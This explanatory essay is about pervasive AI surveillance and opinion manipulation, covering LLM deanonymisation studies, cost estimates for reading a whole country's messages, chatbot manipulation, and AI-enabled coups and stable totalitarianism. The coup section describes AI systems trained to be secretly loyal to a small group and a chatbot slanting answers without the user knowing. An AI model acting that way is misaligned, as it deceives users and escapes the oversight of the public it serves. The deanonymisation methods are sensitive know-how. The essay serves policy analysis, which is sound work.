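# Pervasive AI surveillance and opinion manipulation without democratic oversight

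## What the concern is, and what it is not

The concern is that artificial intelligence (AI) systems in ordinary services, such as search engines, social media feeds, chatbots, cameras and public offices, could together watch a whole population and steer what it believes and does, while courts, legislatures, the press and voters have little power to check them. It combines old worries about spying and propaganda with a newer one about dependence on software.

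For example, a woman might ask an AI assistant each morning about the news, her messages and her appointments. Her doorbell camera films the street, and her bank and clinic deal with her through the same assistant. One week she complains to it about a plan to close the local hospital and looks up the time of a protest. Software links the complaint, the search and a camera image from outside the town hall, and raises a score next to her name. From then on her feed carries fewer posts about the hospital. When she asks about the closure, the assistant begins with the arguments in favour, using its information about her mother's heart condition to word them as persuasively as possible. She doesn't know any of this is happening. No judge ordered it, no newspaper can see the score, and giving up the assistant would cut her off from her bank and clinic.

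The full scenario is hypothetical, but several parts of it already exist. *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy*, an August 2025 essay by the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, collects American cases. The State Department had started using AI to help review the social media posts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for signs of sympathy with terrorism. Police served warrants for recordings from Amazon's home speakers, including some made when nobody was talking to the device. A jury found that Meta intentionally recorded the health information of millions of women through a period-tracking app. Immigration officers were using medical and financial details that people had given the government on a promise of privacy.

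### Four conditions

The scenario requires four conditions at once. First, someone or something observes most people in much of what they do. Second, it uses these observations to tailor its influence on them. Third, people depend on the system in daily life and would lose work, money or services by leaving it. Fourth, democratic oversight fails, meaning that voters, legislatures, courts, regulators and the press lack the power to see what the system does, contest it and stop it.

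Each of these can occur without the others, and often does so harmlessly. Average-speed cameras read the number plate of every car on a stretch of road, but they send nobody a tailored message, and a driver can challenge the fine in court. A party that polls a thousand voters and then runs ads about pensions in one district and rents in another is tailoring its influence without watching the population. Most office workers could still depend on a search engine that kept no records and gave everyone the same results. A secret court that tries a handful of defendants is entirely outside public control, yet it may observe no one outside the courtroom and play no part in ordinary life.

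Observation, influence and dependence reinforce one another. Observation makes influence more precise, while dependence supplies the data and keeps people from leaving. Venkatasubramanian describes data collection as a ratchet, because a prediction about one person requires data about many, and whoever has collected the data can sell it to others who want to make different predictions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI risks, notes that people have gradually come to need a phone number or a smartphone to take part in society. AI systems controlled by a handful of companies could become the next such requirement.

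Much of what people discuss under this heading therefore falls outside the concern. A city full of cameras under a working data protection law has a privacy problem, perhaps a bad one, but citizens can still correct it. A lone propagandist with a chatbot cannot monitor or control the population.

Surveillance can be "all-encompassing" without being designed as a single system. The doorbell, the speaker, the health app and the visa review each have their own purpose, but they in effect become one system when data passes between them or when one authority can demand it from all of them. Counting separate products can also overstate how independent they are, because many may run on the same few models. Grey and Segerie count five companies that control the general-purpose models on which other applications depend.

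### Who is in charge

Three versions of the concern differ in who holds the power, and each calls for a different remedy.

States are the most familiar candidates for carrying out this kind of surveillance and manipulation. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay on AI risks in January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes its warning about authoritarian governments, above all China's, which Amodei describes as already running a high-tech surveillance state. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei lists mass surveillance and years of personalised propaganda among the tools that autocracies could turn on their own citizens. He also argues that democracies should not adopt uses of AI that would make them more like those adversaries. An elected government may build the infrastructure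 with good intentions, but a later one inherits it. In *DIRNSA Fired*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025) fears a successor that could watch every move its opponents make and so never lose office.

A company could hold the same power without an army or a police force. Amodei, who runs an AI company and finds the point awkward to make, ranks AI companies as the next risk after authoritarian governments, because they own the data centres, know the models best and in some cases are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. In practice the state and company risks overlap, because a state can use a warrant to obtain a company's data as evidence, as happened with the recordings from home speakers.

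In the remaining version, no human is effectively in charge. Officials and managers hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, each for a sensible reason such as speed or cost, until the people who nominally decide can no longer follow or reverse what the systems do. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power. Grey and Segerie describe administrative software that already processes large numbers of regulatory and enforcement decisions without meaningful supervision. Replacing a bad government or breaking up a company would do little to solve this problem, since there may be no one in control to replace.

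### Surveillance, persuasion and manipulation

Surveillance is the systematic collection of information about people to know, manage or influence what they do. It becomes mass surveillance when it covers a whole population rather than only people already suspected of something. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people hold back lawful speech or action because they may be being watched. This can happen even if nobody ever looks at the data.

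Persuasion is harder to define. In experiments on AI, it usually means changing beliefs or behaviour through any communication, including honest argument, so a finding that a chatbot persuades people is not in itself evidence of anything sinister. Philosophers often use the word more narrowly. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) reserves it for giving people reasons or incentives that they can weigh for themselves, and contrasts it with coercion, which removes every acceptable option but one. A coerced person still understands what is happening and why, whereas manipulation interferes with the decision-making itself. A companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how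 that person decides.

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation usually exploits a weakness but must be covert, because a person who notices an influence can treat it as one more consideration and discount it. Other philosophers disagree, pointing to influence that seems manipulative even when it is open, such as a blatant guilt trip. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who gives in to an obvious guilt trip has simply acted on a bad reason.

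The definition is hard to apply to a chatbot that says only true things. Suppose a man asks one whether his city should charge drivers to enter the centre. The chatbot has months of his past conversations, which show that he worries about money. It gives him five accurate facts, all about cost, but leaves out that residents on his income would pay nothing. He decides against the charge.

Susser and colleagues argue that accurate information can still be manipulative. They give the example of a campaign in which Minnesota told residents that 90% of them pay their taxes, hoping to shame the rest, and judge it plausibly manipulative because its purpose may have been hidden. Whether a chatbot's answer is manipulative depends on what the man could reasonably assume about it, not on whether it leaves something out, since every answer does. If he had asked for the best case against the charge, he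 would know he was hearing one side, and the chatbot would be persuading him. If it presents itself as a neutral adviser when its operator has told it to favour one side, the operator is exploiting an assumption of neutrality that its own instruction made false. Susser and colleagues make a similar point about cigarette warnings. Smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there, but they would rightly feel manipulated if they learned that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to print them.

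Perhaps nobody told the chatbot to slant its answers, and it learned in training that people like answers that match their worries. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires intent, so by their definition nobody has manipulated the man. It works better here to define manipulation by its mechanism, as influence that bypasses people's own judgement by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses. This definition covers the chatbot that nobody instructed, and it suits a debate in which AI systems themselves may end up in charge. Such cases are still hard to detect, because the conversation would read the same whether the slant came from the operator or from the training. Only someone with access to the instructions and the training records could tell the difference.

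Trying to manipulate people is also different from succeeding. Cambridge Analytica, a political advertising firm, set out to exploit what it knew about individual voters. Susser and colleagues count its methods as manipulative practices, but add that how much those methods changed anyone's vote is still unknown.

### How bad it would be

People who agree on all of this may still have harms of very different sizes in mind. A societal risk is a risk of widespread damage to institutions, rights or public life, which need not be extreme or permanent. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible, and existential when it would end humanity or permanently prevent it from reaching its potential. Laws and companies use other thresholds for catastrophic risk.

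Surveillance and manipulation could fall under any of these headings. Grey and Segerie list authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people as a catastrophic risk, but their threshold is a tenth of the world's population, now more than 800 million, so this example may fall below it. They class a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove as an existential risk, even if it killed no one. That classification depends mostly on how long the regime would last, which is the hardest thing to forecast. They also separate decisive failures, in which a system crosses a threshold and collapses quickly, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms reinforce each other until they amount to a catastrophe. The erosion of privacy and public debate would most naturally be accumulative, which makes it easy to miss while it is happening.

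### From the panopticon to the chatbot

The oldest image in this debate is the panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. A guard in a central tower could see into every cell, but the prisoners could not see the guard, so they had to behave as if someone were always watching. George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) moved this surveillance into the home, where the state used the same screen to broadcast propaganda and watch the viewer. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents showing that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk. A court had approved the collection in secret, so there was some oversight, but the public could not see or challenge it.

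Totalitarianism entered the study of global risks at about the same time. *Totalitarianism*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, lists a 2008 chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan and a 2018 research agenda by Allan Dafoe, who connected the subject to AI. The entry describes the literature as very small and notes that AI might also destabilise totalitarian regimes. Large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, then expanded what was possible in both surveillance and manipulation. The bulk phone records of 2013 showed who had called whom and when, whereas a language model can read and summarise what people wrote and compose a different reply for each of them. People also tell chatbots things that a wiretap would not have caught.

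Many people now use AI assistants. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion, about one in seven people worldwide. The figure was still above 1.2 billion in early December, with more than 100 million paying customers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), which lists 400 million weekly users for February 2025. Google reports a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, and Meta reported more than a billion for its assistant in autumn 2025. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* notes that these monthly counts are not comparable with OpenAI's weekly ones. The counts also can't be added together to get a total number of users, because many people use more than one assistant.

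These numbers measure reach but reveal little about dependence, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week can stop tomorrow. Software that acts for its users better indicates where dependence might come from. NDTV's *OpenAI Wants ChatGPT To Be The App Store For AI* describes agents that run continuously. Similar programs already manage calendars, book reservations and sort email. OpenAI did not offer its agents to individual users in the European Union, Switzerland or the United Kingdom at launch because of regulations there, so in this case at least the law still limited deployment to some extent.

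### Where people disagree

Writers take four competing positions on pervasive AI surveillance and opinion manipulation. Some argue that such a system could become permanent, a catastrophe that no later generation could undo. Others focus on the present and argue that AI is already doing serious harm to self-government. Sceptics think both groups overstate the danger, because people are hard to persuade and institutions are tougher than they look. A fourth group defends some degree of pervasive monitoring or algocracy (government in which algorithms largely make or shape public decisions), arguing that the alternatives could be worse.

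This disagreement is partly about values, which no experiment can settle, but it also involves three questions of fact. The first is whether AI surveillance suppresses opposition. If protest regularly survives it, permanent control becomes much less plausible. The second is whether AI can change the opinions of a whole population, and for how long. Small shifts that fade within weeks would favour the sceptics, while lasting ones would strengthen both of the alarmed positions. The third is whether courts, legislatures and companies still set limits. Defenders of monitoring need those limits as much as its critics do, because watchers whom nobody can stop are themselves a danger.

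## How AI can watch a population and act on what it learns

To steer people by watching them, a system would have to collect records, link them to individuals, read them, draw inferences, act on those inferences and learn from how people responded. Governments and companies did most of this long before modern AI, but slowly, or for only a few people at a time. AI has greatly reduced the labor of reading records, but it has done much less to make guesses about a person's intentions reliable.

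### Collecting records and putting a name to them

Most of the records used to watch a population are by-products of ordinary services. Phones log their owners' locations, card companies log purchases, messaging apps log who writes to whom, and chatbots now log whole conversations. Schneier (2026) notes in *AI and Spying* that e-readers also log what people read.

In some American cities, cameras made by Flock Safety already routinely detect people and follow them as they move, and the footage is sharp enough to show a pedestrian's clothes. According to the WBUR radio programme *Inside the AI surveillance state*, a researcher working with the news outlet 404 Media found at least 60 of these cameras open to the internet without a password. Anyone could watch live or download a month of recordings.

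A record is of limited use until someone knows whose it is. Finding out is often trivial, because the same phone number or email address appears in another record that identifies the person. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, gives the example of someone who once used an anonymous X account to log in to a delivery service. That login is enough to tie the account to a real name and perhaps a home address. Data of this kind is on sale, though this does not necessarily mean that governments may lawfully buy it.

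Accounts without such a tie used to be fairly safe, because unmasking one took a skilled investigator hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to automate the work. A language model first summarizes a user's posts into a profile of jobs, places, interests and other personal details. Software then searches a large pool of known people for the most similar profiles. A stronger model compares the best candidates and gives a confidence score, and the operator discards any match below a chosen threshold. In a test that matched 987 LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, the method found 45% of the true matches when the threshold was set so that 99% of its guesses were right. An older technique that needs structured data found 0.1%.

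In a separate test, AI agents with web search identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users from summaries with names and links removed, for $1 to $4 per person. At that price, trying it on ten million people would cost $10 million to $40 million, but the success rate would probably be lower. All 338 had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities, so they were presumably less careful than someone with a reason to hide.

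### Naming an author from a single text

A later experiment removed the internet access and the pool of candidates. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models also had no writing samples, so they could draw only on what they had learned in training. To rule out simple memorisation, the researchers used texts whose authorship had never been public, or texts that appeared after the training data ended for nearly all the models.

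The largest set was 15,136 anonymous reviews, written by 3,342 reviewers, of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. One of the researchers had co-chaired the conference programme and ran these tests alone, so that no colleague saw the reviews. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. The figure was 49% for Claude Opus 5.5, 38% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 22% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model anyone can download.

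On the discussion site Reddit, Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of recent comments. The figure was 69% for users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, 13% for those with 1 to 50 posts, and 2% for those with none. On the recent public texts, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or higher for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those answers were right. Someone using the method could therefore discard the low-confidence answers and rely on the rest.

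ICML reviewers are unusual because most of them publish constantly in a field that is well covered in AI models' training data. When Fable 5.2 rated a reviewer's name as completely unfamiliar, it never identified that person's reviews. The method is therefore a far greater threat to prolific writers, who probably include many journalists, academics and activists, than to people who rarely post. Prolific writers have few defences. Deleting old posts doesn't remove them from a model that has already been trained on them, and when Desai and colleagues had an AI paraphrase Reddit comments to disguise their style, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 17% to 10%. The models refused fewer than 2% of the requests.

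Identifying authors matters where people still use pseudonyms. A phone company or an AI assistant that requires a login doesn't need to do this, because it already knows who its customers are.

### From who met whom to what they said

Schneier calls it surveillance when a detective follows a man and reports where he went, whom he met and what he bought, and spying when the detective bugs the man's phone and reports what he said. The term "mass surveillance" usually covers both. The internet made it practical to follow everyone, but spying on everyone remained impractical because somebody still had to listen to the recorded calls.

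Keyword filters were a poor substitute for reading messages. A filter that searched for "hospital" and "march" would flag a nurse arranging her hospital shifts for March but miss a protester writing "see you by the fountain at six, bring the banner". A language model that has the rest of the conversation can usually tell which message is about a protest. Schneier notes that Chinese censorship by word or phrase is coarse and easy to get around, and suspects that Google stopped using the contents of Gmail to personalise advertisements because keywords revealed too little to be useful.

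For a long time, the shortage of people to review surveillance data protected the public about as well as any law did. Ball, who reported on the Snowden documents for the Guardian, recalls that the National Security Agency had spent billions of dollars on mass collection and could show Congress little more than the detection of one $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. There are cameras all over London, but hardly anyone looks at the footage, even after a bicycle theft.

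Schneier (2023) predicted in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* that AI would remove this limit. Language models can summarise a meeting, sort millions of conversations by topic and report who is discussing what. They make mistakes, as human listeners do, but an operator can run as many copies as it can pay for.

Stored data also lets a watcher search the past without having a suspect in advance. With location records alone, an analyst could look for pairs of phones that moved towards each other, were switched off for an hour and came back on while moving apart, which may indicate a secret meeting. With the contents of conversations, the analyst could look for the person who first gave an instruction that others passed on, or for people who intend to go to a protest.

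### What it costs to read everything

If each person in a country of ten million produces 10,000 words a day in messages, posts, documents and conversations with chatbots, the country produces 100 billion words a day. AI companies charge by the token, which is a piece of a word. At about 1.3 tokens per word, the country produces 130 billion tokens a day.

*OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) lists GPT-6 Luna, a small model for routine work, at $0.10 per million tokens read. At that price, reading everything the country wrote would cost $13,000 a day. Writing a hundred-word note on every resident would add $650, at $0.50 per million tokens written.

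At 250 words a minute, a person can read 120,000 words in eight hours. The same job would need about 830,000 analysts working every day, one for every twelve residents. At $100 a day each, they would cost $83 million a day, more than 6,000 times as much as Luna.

Better models cost more. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) lists the prices of OpenAI's two newer models, and OpenAI's own price list, *Pricing*, still includes a model from April 2024 for comparison.

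| Model | Price per million tokens read | Cost per day | Cost per resident per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $13,000 | $0.47 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $260,000 | $9.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $1.04 million | $38 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | $10 | $1.3 million | $47 |

An operator could save money by having Luna read everything and pass only the most interesting 1% to Astra, the most expensive model. This would cost about $23,400 a day in total. Lermen and colleagues similarly kept costs down by using a cheap model to choose candidates and a better one to check them.

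Speech is more expensive to monitor than text because it must first be transcribed. OpenAI charges from $0.003 a minute for transcription. Ten thousand spoken words last a little over an hour, so transcribing that much speech from every resident each day would cost about $2 million a day, some 150 times the cost of having Luna read the transcripts. That is $73 per resident per year, which a determined government could afford.

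These sums leave out the cost of storage, staff and, most importantly, obtaining the communications. End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, still keeps out anyone without access to either phone. A commercial supplier might also refuse the work, though a state could run a freely available model on its own machines. The estimate is rough, but even if the true cost were ten times higher, AI would still be cheaper than human readers. Lower prices also support innocent uses, and OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* promotes them as a way to make large-scale document analysis and the sorting of customer enquiries economical.

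### Guessing at traits and intentions

Language models can often infer facts that people never stated. Lermen and colleagues cite research in which models inferred people's location, occupation and income from their writing with high accuracy, and another system that extracted sensitive details from pseudonymous accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy. Researchers can check these inferences against the truth. Intentions are harder to check, because a person who might go to a protest on Saturday may not have decided yet. Training a model on past arrests doesn't solve this, because the model learns whom the police arrested rather than who was planning something.

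Even a very accurate system runs into trouble when it looks for something rare. Suppose 1,000 of the ten million residents are planning an attack. Software catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everybody else. It flags 990 real plotters, misses 10, and also flags 99,990 innocent people, because 1% of a very large number is still a large number. The share of flags that are correct is

990 / (990 + 99,990) ≈ 1%.

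This happens because plotters are rare. If a million residents were plotting, the same software would correctly flag 990,000 people and wrongly flag 90,000, so 92% of its flags would be right.

The operator could demand stronger evidence before flagging anyone. Lermen and colleagues estimate that when only one account in 10,000 has a true match, as in the example, a strict threshold could keep 90% of identifications correct while finding at least 9% of the real matches. At those rates, the system would catch 90 plotters, miss 910 and flag 10 innocent people. It would be much fairer but a poor defence against attacks. The estimate is also shaky, because it requires a false-alarm rate of about one in a million, and the researchers had only 5,000 accounts without a match to measure that rate.

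A police force that wants to be fair can't justify arresting or searching someone because of a flag that is wrong 99 times out of 100, but it could use such flags to decide whom to check further. Spending an hour on each of the roughly 101,000 flagged people would occupy nearly 60 officers for a year, which is feasible. But the checks would intrude on almost 100,000 people who had done nothing, and an hour may not be enough to rule out an intention.

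A government that wants to frighten its opponents needs much less accuracy. If the software looked for 1,000 protest organisers instead of plotters, and an officer visited every flagged address, one resident in a hundred would get a visit and most people would hear of someone who had. Organisers would still be 99 times as likely as anyone else to be visited, which would give everybody a reason to avoid organising. Random visits wouldn't have this effect, because keeping quiet would offer no protection. The software therefore has to be somewhat accurate, but even if it caught only half the organisers, they would still be 50 times as likely as other residents to be visited. This arithmetic can't show whether people really do fall silent, which requires evidence about protest.

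### Acting on people and learning from the response

An operator can act on a flag or a profile by sending police or refusing a visa, which the person concerned will notice even if they don't know the reason. The operator can also change a feed algorithm (the software that chooses and orders posts) or an assistant's answers, as in the hospital example, and people can easily miss these changes. False alarms matter least to the operator when the action is hard to notice. Sending officers to 100,000 wrong addresses takes staff and causes resentment, whereas altering 100,000 feeds by mistake costs almost nothing and produces few complaints.

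Some of these actions are already happening. The US State Department uses AI to help review student visa holders' posts, which puts the AI's reading one step away from a serious penalty. Ball links to a 404 Media report that police used Flock's cameras to track a man across state lines and find a pretext to search his car for cannabis. Using an AI assistant to shift a whole population's political views on its operator's behalf remains conjecture.

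Observation could make such influence more effective by showing who is undecided and therefore worth trying to persuade, which arguments touch on a person's worries, and when that person is paying attention. It could also help in choosing a messenger. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 imitate Reddit users given only a username and a forum. For accounts that the model knew well and had identified from real comments, it attributed at least one of its two imitations to the real user in 45% of cases. This suggests a way to impersonate people's friends and colleagues, but the same model wrote and judged the imitations, and human readers might be harder to fool.

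An experiment on email fraud, cited by Lermen and colleagues, came closer to testing the whole sequence from profile to message. AI agents searched public information about their targets, compiled comprehensive profiles of 88% of them and wrote deceptive emails. People clicked on the links in these emails about as often as on those in emails written by human experts. Clicking a link is a much smaller step than changing a political opinion, however, and other experiments have tried to measure whether personal details make AI more persuasive about politics.

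The operator could then use people's responses to improve its messages. It would send different versions of a message to different groups, observe what people do next, and send the more successful version to everyone else. Watching a large population helps because small effects can't be detected reliably in small groups. To detect reliably that a message cut attendance at protests from 2% of people to 1.8%, an experimenter would need about 73,000 people in each of two groups. A university can rarely run an experiment that large, but a national messaging service with location data could do it in an afternoon.

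Advertisers and social media companies already run loops like this on clicks, purchases and viewing time, where the response is immediate and easy to count. But beliefs change slowly and for many reasons, and nobody can observe them directly, so a system rewarded for reactions may only get better at provoking them. It is unclear whether anyone could make the loop work for the political opinions of a whole country.

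Ball describes a hypothetical case in which most of the chain operates together. Federal agents arrive in an American city, and software matches the accounts that announce protests to real names. AI-run personas with months of posting history join the organisers' Signal and Telegram groups, where they can read encrypted messages as members. Facial recognition systems then alert police when particular people cross a line, and mass arrests follow. Ball says that all the technology exists and that only policy and budgets prevent this from happening.

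This seems right about each part but less certain about the combination, because errors compound. If linking, reading and inference each work 90% of the time and fail independently, all three succeed for 73% of people. A linking mistake also attaches an accurate summary to the wrong name. A government prepared to arrest the wrong people could tolerate these errors. Its plan also wouldn't depend on changing anyone's opinions, so it could go ahead even if the feedback loop never worked.

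## The case that it could become a permanent catastrophe

A government that used AI to arrest every protest organiser in a city would do great harm, but later generations might still remove it, as they have removed others. Anyone who calls AI surveillance and manipulation an existential risk has to explain why the harm would be permanent. Writers offer two explanations. In one, a ruler or small group deliberately uses AI to eliminate everything that has brought down such regimes before. In the other, people lose control of their institutions without a tyrant, through many smaller changes that nobody planned as a whole.

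### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

The argument about deliberate tyranny begins with the history of totalitarian governments, which go further than ordinary dictatorships by demanding that the whole population serve the state. In *The totalitarian threat*, the 2008 chapter that the EA Forum entry lists, the economist Bryan Caplan asked how long such governments could last. In extracts posted on the economics site Econlib in 2005, he observes that the main examples were short-lived. Hitler's regime ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and its Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let people in China return to fairly normal lives. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be brief, in which case totalitarianism is hardly a global catastrophic risk, or whether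 the world was lucky, in which case a future regime could study its predecessors' mistakes and avoid them.

Caplan's answer is based on succession. War destroyed Hitler's regime, but the Soviet and Chinese ones changed when less committed people inherited them. In a later post on Econlib (2010), Caplan argues that the Soviet Union fell because half-hearted Communists such as Mikhail Gorbachev took over and were not ruthless enough to keep power. Stalin, he argues, would have stayed in power in Gorbachev's place by murdering a few million people, beginning with active dissidents. Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary* explains why belief fades. Revolutions favour fanatics who take great risks, but an established regime attracts cautious careerists, who vastly outnumber the fanatics after two generations.

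A regime could try to keep its heirs loyal by shielding them from foreign ideas. But as long as freer countries exist, it has to keep up with them, which requires letting some of its future leaders see how the rest of the world lives. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. He therefore concludes that the most dangerous technology would be anything that solves the problem of succession, and the most dangerous political trend would be movement towards a world government, which would have no rivals to keep up with.

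A change of leader is not a reliable cure, however, because loosening after a dictator's death can stall or reverse, even without AI. In the Democracy Paradox podcast interview *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism* (2026), the political scientist Minxin Pei recalls that in 1987 Deng approved a plan that would have let the new party chief, Zhao Ziyang, carry out political reforms. The party's central committee did not approve it, and the Tiananmen crackdown followed about eighteen months later. Pei thinks China came quite close to becoming less totalitarian, and now warns that it has gone the other way.

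Totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but according to Caplan's chapter, they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power. They used the rest mainly to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers. A permanent regime that could easily watch and steer people might therefore kill far fewer of them and be just as hard to remove.

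### How likely is it?

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall over that period, and rises to 25% if the number falls to one.

These numbers imply a view about world government. Suppose that a single world government has probability *p*, and that every other future carries only the 0.1% risk. Then

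0.25*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*) = 0.05,

which gives *p* ≈ 20%. The true figure behind Caplan's estimate could be lower, because a world with only three or four countries left would presumably be riskier than today's. Either way, almost all of the risk comes from futures in which countries have merged or conquered one another. Someone who thinks this unlikely should put the danger far below 5%.

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, applies the argument to AI and covers roughly the next century. Stable totalitarianism means total political control over a population that lasts for centuries or longer. The profile gives a 25% chance that technology will make this possible, a 25% chance that someone will then attempt it, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed. Multiplying these gives about 0.3%, or 1 in 320.

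This is close to Caplan's estimate once both are put on the same timescale. Caplan's 5% covers ten centuries, which is about 0.5% per century if the risk is spread evenly. The two estimates describe slightly different events, since 80,000 Hours also lists the permanent loss of a single large country among the ways it could happen. Both are guesses, as Caplan and 80,000 Hours admit, and their agreement is weak evidence because 80,000 Hours draws on Caplan's work. The 5% chance of success is the least certain of the three numbers in the 80,000 Hours estimate, because it covers beating every rival, crushing resistance and solving succession. Raising it to 50% would raise the total to about 3%.

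### What AI would have to change

To make such a regime permanent, its rulers would have to find opponents early, prevent new opposition from forming, do without human soldiers and officials, make their policy outlive them, and face no serious competitor abroad. Surveillance could help with the first of these and manipulation with the second. The other three mainly require AI that can fight, govern and do research in place of people.

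A resistance movement is weakest at the start, when it has to recruit people without knowing whom to trust. 80,000 Hours expects surveillance and better lie detection to help dictators find and crush such movements before they become a threat. This is easier to imagine now than it was for Caplan in 2008, because AI can read a whole country's messages cheaply. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, add that governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use fully. Most people have probably broken some minor rule about tax, parking or building work. If AI checked everyone's records, a ruler could prosecute only the people who had signed a petition, and every case might be legally sound. How well surveillance suppresses opposition in practice is an empirical question. Much of the evidence comes from Chinese policing, and some writers argue that autocrats'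 own systems mislead them.

Finding opponents doesn't reduce their number, and harsh policing may create more. Manipulation could keep them from acting together, even if it didn't make the ruler more popular. Suppose 60% of a country's people want the government gone, but each of them believes only 10% do. Few will risk a march they expect to be small. A feed algorithm that hid signs of discontent could keep them from learning how many others agree, which is probably easier than changing what they think of the government. Davidson and colleagues make a similar point about coups, which often succeed by giving the impression that they have already won.

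But Caplan's history suggests that this would leave an important weakness. In that account, the Soviet Union fell because its own leaders lost faith, and manipulating the public would not have prevented that. A ruler would also have to manipulate the next generation of rulers, who may be the hardest people to fool because they would know how the system works.

### Replacing the people who can refuse

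Even a dictator needs people to fight, run the government and produce goods. Davidson and colleagues argue that human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. Soldiers often refuse to help with coups, and officials resign or leak documents. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating him. A third official did fire the prosecutor, but the refusals showed the public that something was badly wrong.

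AI that could do these jobs would remove the need to ask people to do them. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group could end up controlling such AI. A head of state could openly demand AI systems that obey the head of state. Someone at an AI company could train systems to be secretly loyal and to pass that loyalty on to the systems they help build. A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for planning, hacking or weapons design that nobody else could match.

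This matters even if a military is only partly automated. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Forces this small can win when the rest of the army stands aside. A coup leader might therefore need only a modest number of obedient machines and a way to keep the human soldiers in their barracks.

*AI-Enabled Coups* describes a hypothetical case in which a democracy's head of state centralises AI development on grounds of national security and gains exclusive access to the best systems. These systems help the ruling party win landslide elections with carefully targeted messages. The leader then uses the systems to watch the population, bring selective lawsuits against opponents, and stage a cyberattack that investigators blame on a foreign power. The leader uses the attack to justify emergency powers. By the time the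 leader dissolves the legislature, too few people are both willing and able to object.

After a coup, the ruler could replace even loyal supporters with machines. Strikes would lose much of their force because the economy would no longer depend on the strikers. This ability to replace people matters most for permanence, because surveillance only lets a ruler identify who is disobeying, which is of little use if a million people disobey and the police refuse to act.

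It also depends on AI well beyond what existed when Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025. Their scenarios require systems that outperform top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development, and in some cases robots that fully replace soldiers. The ruler would also have to get these systems past the people who buy and test them. Davidson and colleagues think countermeasures could make the danger very low. They recommend, for example, that militaries buy AI from several independent developers, that outside auditors look for secret loyalties, and that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup.

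### Keeping a policy alive after its author

A ruler who has replaced everyone else will still die, but 80,000 Hours suggests that an AI with full control of the army and the surveillance system could continue to pursue the ruler's goals. Engineers could keep many copies of the program, correct any errors and move it to new hardware as the old wore out. This would be a form of lock-in, a situation so stable that later generations cannot change it.

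To be permanent, such a regime would have to be extraordinarily stable, and one much more durable than any past tyranny could still be far from permanent. A regime with a constant 1% chance of falling each year would last a century on average, longer than the Soviet Union did, but its chance of lasting a thousand years would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Halving the annual risk would still leave that chance below 1%. For even odds of lasting a thousand years, the annual risk would have to be about 0.07%, or 1 in 1,400.

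Defenders of the argument can reply that the annual risk would not be constant. AI might eliminate some causes of collapse, so a regime that survived its first few decades would face hardly any danger afterwards. This is possible, but defenders would have to show that no new causes could replace the old ones. For example, the people who first seized power might quarrel over the AI's instructions, or the AI might make a disastrous mistake that no human was left to correct.

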